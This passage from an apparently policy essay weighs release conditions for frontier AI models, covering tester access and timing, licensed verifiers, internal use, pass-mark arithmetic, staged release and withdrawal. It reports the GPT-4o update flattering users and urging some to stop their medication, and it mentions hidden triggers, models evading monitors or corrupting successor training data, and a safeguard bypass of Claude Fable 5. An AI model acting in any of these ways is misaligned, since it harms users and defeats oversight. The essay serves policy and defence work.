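According to the last entry in the table, any test used as a release condition is a candidate for the third level. Ruling out a danger is even harder with less access, because black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding hidden triggers.

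Information matters nearly as much. A tester who doesn't know the system prompt may think the model can't answer a question when it has been instructed not to. Testers also need the list of tools, the sampling settings and, ideally, the design of the harness. They can use the developer's own results to find gaps and to check whether the developer tested only with the safeguards switched on. METR once received only an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

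Developers have good reason to be cautious about giving testers access. A tester can work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, and with deeper access might be able to reconstruct part of its weights. Leaked notes on how to defeat a classifier would help attackers. Other industries handle similar risks with on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Testers can also examine a model's internals through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of the weights.

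Testers have been shorter of time than of access. The European code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External testers got only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. SecureBio produced its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

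Testers who get three weeks or less mostly run existing tests. They rarely have time to build a harness for the new model or repeat a run that failed, so finding no problems mainly rules out obvious ones.

The American executive order gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser outside the White House, secured the shorter window. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* supports the cut, arguing that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Thirty days is about 21 working days, so the American maximum is roughly as long as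 the European minimum.

Longer testing makes it harder to test the version that will be released. If testers start 20 business days before release, the developer will probably keep changing the model, and their results will describe an older version. One solution is for testers to spend the 20 days on a near-final checkpoint, building their tools and finding where the model is weakest. The developer then freezes the release version, and the testers have perhaps five more days to repeat the most informative tests on it. If the results differ by more than a margin set in advance, the testing period starts again. Developers will dislike the risk of a restart, but they can reduce it by making fewer late changes.

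### Who does the testing

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lowest, since it profits from a pass | Knows the model best | Complete |
| Paid auditor | Limited if the developer chooses and pays it | Varies widely | Whatever the contract allows |
| Licensed verifier | Subject to conflict rules, but the developer may still choose it | A regulator checks it | A legal right to records, staff and systems |
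| Government institute | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure | Strong where classified knowledge helps | Mostly voluntary so far |

No type of tester is best on every criterion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that internal reviewers risk conflicts of interest, while outside reviewers may lack important data. The paper also distinguishes an audit, which mainly examines results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how an organisation produced them. Checking that the tested version is the one released requires some of the work of assurance, because the assessor has to see how the developer decides which file goes to the servers, as well as the test scores.

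Government institutes are not guaranteed to be independent, even though they have no product to sell. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, by then named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants a favoured company to succeed, or a critic to fail, could pressure such a tester without leaving a record.

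Secrecy makes that harder to detect. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the arrangement has been "voluntary" in name only since the government used export controls against Anthropic's models. As of October, the administration had not published the framework (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so it was unclear which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing those models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access because of an American rule that it cannot read.

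### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would require each applicant for a licence as an independent verification organisation to submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks.

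A verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would have to describe any limit on the verifier's access. The verifier could lose its licence if it departed from its plan, lost its independence, or if technology made its methods obsolete. It would also have a strong reason to report weaknesses, because if a model it had verified fell short, it would keep its licence only if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

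Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. He argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas verifiers can revise their methods as models change. He also argues that competition would attract skilled people and that the threat of losing a licence would keep verifiers rigorous. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed and promotes this model of verification, makes a similar case, but also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

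The main worry is capture, in which a checker comes to serve the industry it checks. Each developer would choose its own verifier. King expects developers to avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive, and regards this as an advantage. But a thorough verifier may well look slow and expensive to the company it is assessing. There would also be few clients, perhaps fewer than ten, so losing one could cost a verifier much of its income. The bill bars developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers largely to the Under Secretary. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the bill a meaningful step but thinks it lacks both truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

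Good experimental evidence on this point comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In a trial of 473 plants published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

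The bill includes something like the rechecks, since the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but it lacks the random assignment and the central fund. Adding them would weaken the competition that King values, and a randomly assigned verifier might lack the right expertise. As a compromise, the developer could choose the verifier for most reports, and the government could assign a different one for every third report.

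The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few organisations would apply if a single disaster could bankrupt them, but this protection also means that a careless verifier risks little more than losing its licence.

Some developers might avoid the system altogether. King points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still escape the top tier because it had little revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even though developers keep building more capable models with the same compute.

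### Models at work before release

A model can do harm before it is released. Staff use unreleased models to write code, generate training data and test other models. A misaligned or compromised model could insert security flaws, distort safety research or corrupt the data used to train its successor. In the paper on internal use, Charnock and colleagues add that thieves or insiders could misuse such models with little outside oversight. Internal use is already extensive. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview widely in-house during the later stages of its development, and reported that its staff felt on average four times as productive with it.

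Release conditions take effect too late to cover a developer's internal use of a model, and the rules that apply earlier mostly require reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European code asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Neither specifies what information to include. The FRONTIER Act would also require summaries, normally every three months, and would extend the verifiers' assessments to internal use.

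Charnock and colleagues propose details that would make such reports more useful. These include how long models run without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, which uses the developer prohibits, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Most of these details come from the developer's logs, so an assessor with access could check them against a sample. Publishing everything could expose trade secrets or help a model evade its monitors, so the paper suggests publishing summaries and giving regulators fuller reports.

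A drafter could turn some of these details into a condition for internal use, with a separate pass mark. For example, the condition could bar staff from giving a new checkpoint access to the training system until outside testers had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring around it and the developer had fixed every serious flaw they found. Three weeks can be enough to find some. David Rein of METR recently spent that long attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

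The condition should also cover models that help with the tests. If an unreleased model wrote the questions or graded the answers, the result depends partly on a system that outsiders may never have examined. The release record should include that model's name and hash, and people should regrade a random sample of its work.

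## Deciding on release and what to leave until afterwards

Even when outsiders have tested the right version with enough time and access, somebody has to decide on release without all the evidence they would like, because some of it will exist only once the public uses the model. A rule-maker therefore has to choose how strong the evidence before release must be, what happens if it is missing, and how to handle the questions that have to wait until afterwards.

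### Harms that appear only in use

Some harms are too rare for a test to catch. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A harm that affected one in a million users each week would have affected 500 people, but a week-long trial with 10,000 users would have had only a 1% chance of including one of them.

Other harms build up slowly. A tester who talks to a model for an afternoon can't find out whether a lonely person who talks to it every night for a year will stop seeing friends.

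Users also find uses that the developer didn't plan for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. No test before the release could have measured this growth, but anyone analysing the forum could have noticed it almost as it happened.

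A model that behaves well alone may cause harm when it interacts with other systems. Suppose two shops each let an AI agent set their prices, and each agent learns to match the other's increases. Customers of both shops would pay more, and neither developer would find the problem by testing its own agent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, every few months. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

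The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also tried it with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they weren't designed to detect whether a model was too eager to please. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

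The only warning came from some expert testers who felt uneasy about the model, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and released the update because the users in the trial had liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to get good ratings. Good results may have shown little more than that the training had worked.

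The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. It reinforced people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Dai and colleagues recount that it also encouraged some to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. The new tests should catch the same failure next time, but they can't cover a problem nobody has thought to measure.

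In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Amazon reported a way past the model's safeguards. Outsiders had again quickly found a problem that earlier testing missed. Sexton (2026) adds in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, that the officials Amazon alerted had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI had corrected its own mistake quickly because it controlled the decision and had an older version ready, but Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for withdrawing Fable 5.

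### Most models that fail may be safe

Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous in some defined way. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Safe | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

About 1.2% of the models that pass are dangerous (100 ÷ 8,650), and about 70% of those that fail are safe (950 ÷ 1,350). A developer whose model fails can correctly argue that it is probably safe. But it is about 26 times as likely to be dangerous as a model that passed, which may be reason enough to hold it back.

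Nobody knows what share of models are dangerous, and the results depend heavily on that share. If it were 1%, about 93% of the models that failed would be safe. An agency using this test would then face constant complaints about false alarms and pressure to relax the pass mark, even though the test would be as accurate as before.

The right pass mark depends on what each error costs. If *p* is the chance that a particular model is dangerous, *D* the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *S* the cost of blocking a safe one, release is the cheaper choice when

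p × D < (1 − p) × S

A stricter pass mark catches more of the dangerous models but also blocks more of the safe ones. The table compares the pass mark used above with two other invented ones, again for 10,000 models.

| Pass mark | Dangerous models caught | Safe models failed | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Cheapest when D is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 250 | 190 | Up to about 5 times S |
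| Middle | 80% | 10% | 100 | 950 | About 5 to 25 times S |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 25 | 2,850 | More than about 25 times S |

If releasing a dangerous model does more than about 266 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, even the strict test isn't good enough, and the least harmful policy on average is to release nothing until there is a better test.

The same reasoning applies to the GPT-4o update. Delaying it by two weeks would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected users to find the update fairly subtle. If releasing a harmful update was ten times as bad as delaying a harmless one, delay was the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeded one in 11. The testers' unease would therefore have justified the wait even if such unease was mistaken nine times out of ten.

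Developers whose models fail will ask for a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, allowing one retest would cut the number of safe models blocked from 950 to 95 but raise the number of dangerous models released from 100 to 180. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does less than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A drafter can't measure these harms precisely, but writing down the assumed ratio lets others see why the pass mark was chosen.

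### When the evidence is missing or late

Three American proposals differ on what would happen if testers ran out of time or a developer failed to give them a tool they needed.

| | Evaluation unfinished | Evaluation finds a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | After the deadline, the developer may release | The developer decides, and publishes the finding and its response |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency could block the developer's further models | An agency could block further models or, in extreme cases, restrict those in use |
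| FRONTIER Act | Release can proceed | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the model if the danger is "present or impending" |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, should eventually conduct compulsory evaluations of the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

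In a critical commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that this rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". By the figures above, a model released untested would have a 5% chance of being dangerous, about four times that of a model that had passed. Capacity could well fall short, since Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year.

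Without a deadline like OpenAI's, an agency could block a model indefinitely by never finishing its work. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. A drafter could allow one extension of, say, 15 working days, followed by release to a limited group while testing continued. The clock should stop whenever the developer causes the delay, because otherwise a developer could benefit from handing over its tools late.

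In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) treats missing evidence as a violation. One option it gives lawmakers would let an agency act if a required report or evaluation was incomplete, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The agency could also act on a finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could not substitute its own view of the risk, and might have to ask a court to impose the penalty.

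This gives developers a reason to cooperate with testers, since an incomplete evaluation would put their next release at risk. However, the framework requires independent evaluation regularly, not before each release, so the agency might discover the gap only after the model was public. Anthropic took a different position in its leaked bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a court would decide whether to block a model "without deference" to the government or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving it available.

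The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government, but the burden is lighter than it looks. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. An officer chosen by the Secretary could run the hearing. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A court could then overturn the final order only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary.

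For the first few weeks, then, the Secretary would have to justify the order mainly to the Secretary's own department. That is useful in an emergency but dangerous if the Secretary wants to punish a company. The bill does require each order to state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift the order once they are met.

### The dispute over government gates

A gate is a rule that a company can't release a model until a public body, or a checker it has licensed, agrees. Sexton supports one because companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, and because the government already blocks models without a settled process. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 but met a very different response. That comparison is disputable, since an administration official had said Anthropic's model was ahead of every rival's. Without published criteria,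 though, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated the two companies equally.

Another reason to set conditions before release is that some harm is irreversible. A court can make a company pay after a disaster, but Khan notes that liability does not undo a biological attack or the loss of control over a model. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less than it should if the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

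Opponents reply that delay can kill people too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. The article cites estimates that such delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved product causes harm, but rarely for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented, so officials tend to be too cautious. Delaying an AI model could hold up medical research, better diagnosis and repairs to insecure software at the same time.

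This is a good reason to consider the harm delay can cause and to set deadlines, but it doesn't rule out every gate. The article compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model is typically current. Most of a drug's development time is spent on research and trials, whereas a 30-day check would take up 7 to 10% of the model's useful life. Heart medicine also offers an example in favor of checking first, since doctors adopted the heartbeat drugs on weak evidence and the drugs raised deaths.

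The risk of political abuse is harder to answer. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, asks what would have happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. Developers might start to compete for officials' favour. Sexton accepts that an approval process run by the executive branch could invite this, but thinks unwritten powers are worse. The safeguards in Anthropic's framework would help, particularly the rule that the agency must hold equally capable models to the same standard. But they depend on courts acting within weeks, because a company that wins its case a year later will already have lost the market for that model.

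Both critics also regard AI models as closer to speech than to medicine, and American courts are very reluctant to let officials approve speech before publication. A gate that tests whether a model can break into a hardened server should be easier to defend in court than one that tests the model's opinions, as China's tests of political content do. A drafter can reduce the legal risk by limiting the gate to a few named abilities, though the courts would still have to decide how far speech protections extend.

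Castro's remaining objection is that a national gate can't stop foreign developers from publishing similar models. If one appeared six months later, the gate would have delayed access to those capabilities by at most six months. That delay is still useful if defenders get the model first and use it to repair their systems. Castro also considers weak cybersecurity the underlying problem. Sexton recommends this kind of early access for people who defend critical infrastructure.

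A gate could also favour large companies that can afford lawyers. Limiting it to the biggest developers, as Anthropic's framework would, protects most start-ups. But Khan warns that such requirements can act as a tollbooth for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The regulator should therefore probably pay for a company's first evaluation.

The case for a gate is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and testers can measure the ability that would cause it before release. Neither condition held for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could reverse the update in a day, and an official who checked its test results beforehand would have seen good scores.

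### Writing a condition whose evidence comes later

Some harms can be found only through use. For these, a release condition can limit how far and how long a model spreads before somebody looks at the results. The simplest way is staged access, where a developer gives the model to a small group and then to larger ones. By the rule of three, each larger group can reveal rarer harms. The table illustrates this with invented stages. Because people don't report everything that happens to them, it also covers the case where only one harmed user in ten reports the harm.

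| Stage | Users | Rarest harm with a 95% chance of at least one report, if everyone reports | If one in ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Random sample of customers | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One country or region | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update was one such stage, and the update passed because the company measured the wrong thing. For each stage, a release condition should therefore name a measurement that the developer hasn't used to train the model. It should also set a minimum length for the stage, because two weeks can't reveal a dependence that takes months to form. Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random sample, since people who sign up to try new software may be better at noticing its mistakes.

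Provisional release goes further by making permission expire unless the evidence arrives. Here is an invented example for a chatbot that many people ask about their health:

1. The developer may offer the model to the public for 180 days.
2. By day 120, an assessor appointed before release examines a random sample of 60,000 long conversations, with names removed, and counts those in which the model encourages somebody to stop taking prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor.
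3. If there are six or fewer, the permission becomes permanent for that version.
4. If there are more, or if the report doesn't arrive, the developer must move users back to the previous version by day 180.

Finding six or fewer cases supports a rate below one in 5,000 at 95% confidence. The fourth step matters most because it makes the developer bear the consequences of delays like those in confirmatory drug trials. The assessor should have everything set up before release, as with those trials.

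Developers will object that customers build products on a model and can't easily switch back. That is a fair reason to tell customers when a release is provisional, and to let them choose the older version until the permission becomes permanent.

### Incident reports and limits that trigger withdrawal

Sampling finds only what the assessor looks for, so a condition also needs a way for unexpected problems to be reported. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Anthropic's framework would allow 15 days for reports to the government.

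A drafter has to define what counts as an incident. The bill lists four kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four don't require harm, so the government could learn of near misses. But the GPT-4o update would not have counted as any of these, since no single event could plausibly have injured 50 people.

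A second, lower category could cover widespread behaviour that harms users one at a time, but it would be hard to define. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the incidents it covered still had no settled definition.

One way around this is to collect many small reports and look for patterns, instead of deciding whether each report is serious enough. Dai and colleagues propose such a system, modelled partly on the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could describe what happened. An administrator would group similar reports and compare their number with a baseline. If the number rose too far above the baseline, the administrator would take a previously agreed action, such as returning ChatGPT to its previous version.

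Without such a system, a developer learns mainly about problems that people enjoy sharing. The flattery was widespread, easy to demonstrate and often funny, so complaints spread quickly on social media. A fault that affected only people taking a certain medicine, or speakers of a less common language, might never get that attention.

The limit that triggers action should allow for chance and for growth in the number of users. Suppose a service normally receives 100 reports of one kind a week. If the reports are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 (√100), so 130 would be a clear warning. But if the number of users has doubled, 200 would be normal. News coverage can also produce a surge, and a hostile group could send false reports. Crossing the first limit should therefore start an investigation with a deadline. Automatic withdrawal is better reserved for events that an assessor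 can confirm quickly, such as a working jailbreak above an agreed level of severity.

Withdrawal also has to be technically possible. A condition can require the developer to keep the last fully tested version ready and to show in a drill before release that it can move all users back to that version within, say, 24 hours. OpenAI took about that long to roll back GPT-4o. The drill should include systems customers have built on the model, because those are likely to break first.

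### Why published weights escape these controls

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't limit access to a first group of users, because any of them can share the file with everyone else. Those copies keep working even if permission to use the model expires. The developer also can't see how people use a downloaded model, so Khan concludes that OpenAI's proposed incident reporting would in effect exempt open models.

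An emergency order would also come too late. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would cover modified versions of a suspended model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working independently could keep using them. Even a broader law would be very hard to enforce against thousands of private copies in other countries.

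The public could still report harm from open models, and large hosting sites could remove them, which would slow their spread. But for a drafter, the inability to recall a model mainly makes releasing a dangerous one more harmful. By the arithmetic above, an open model therefore needs a stricter pass mark than the same model would need as a hosted service.

A condition could also require the developer to run the model as a hosted service for six months before publishing its weights. During that time the developer could use staged access, incident reports and withdrawal, and would probably discover problems like GPT-4o's flattery. But the hosted model would still have its safeguards, so the developer would learn little about what people could do after removing them. Testers would have to retrain copies of the model during the same six months to find that out.
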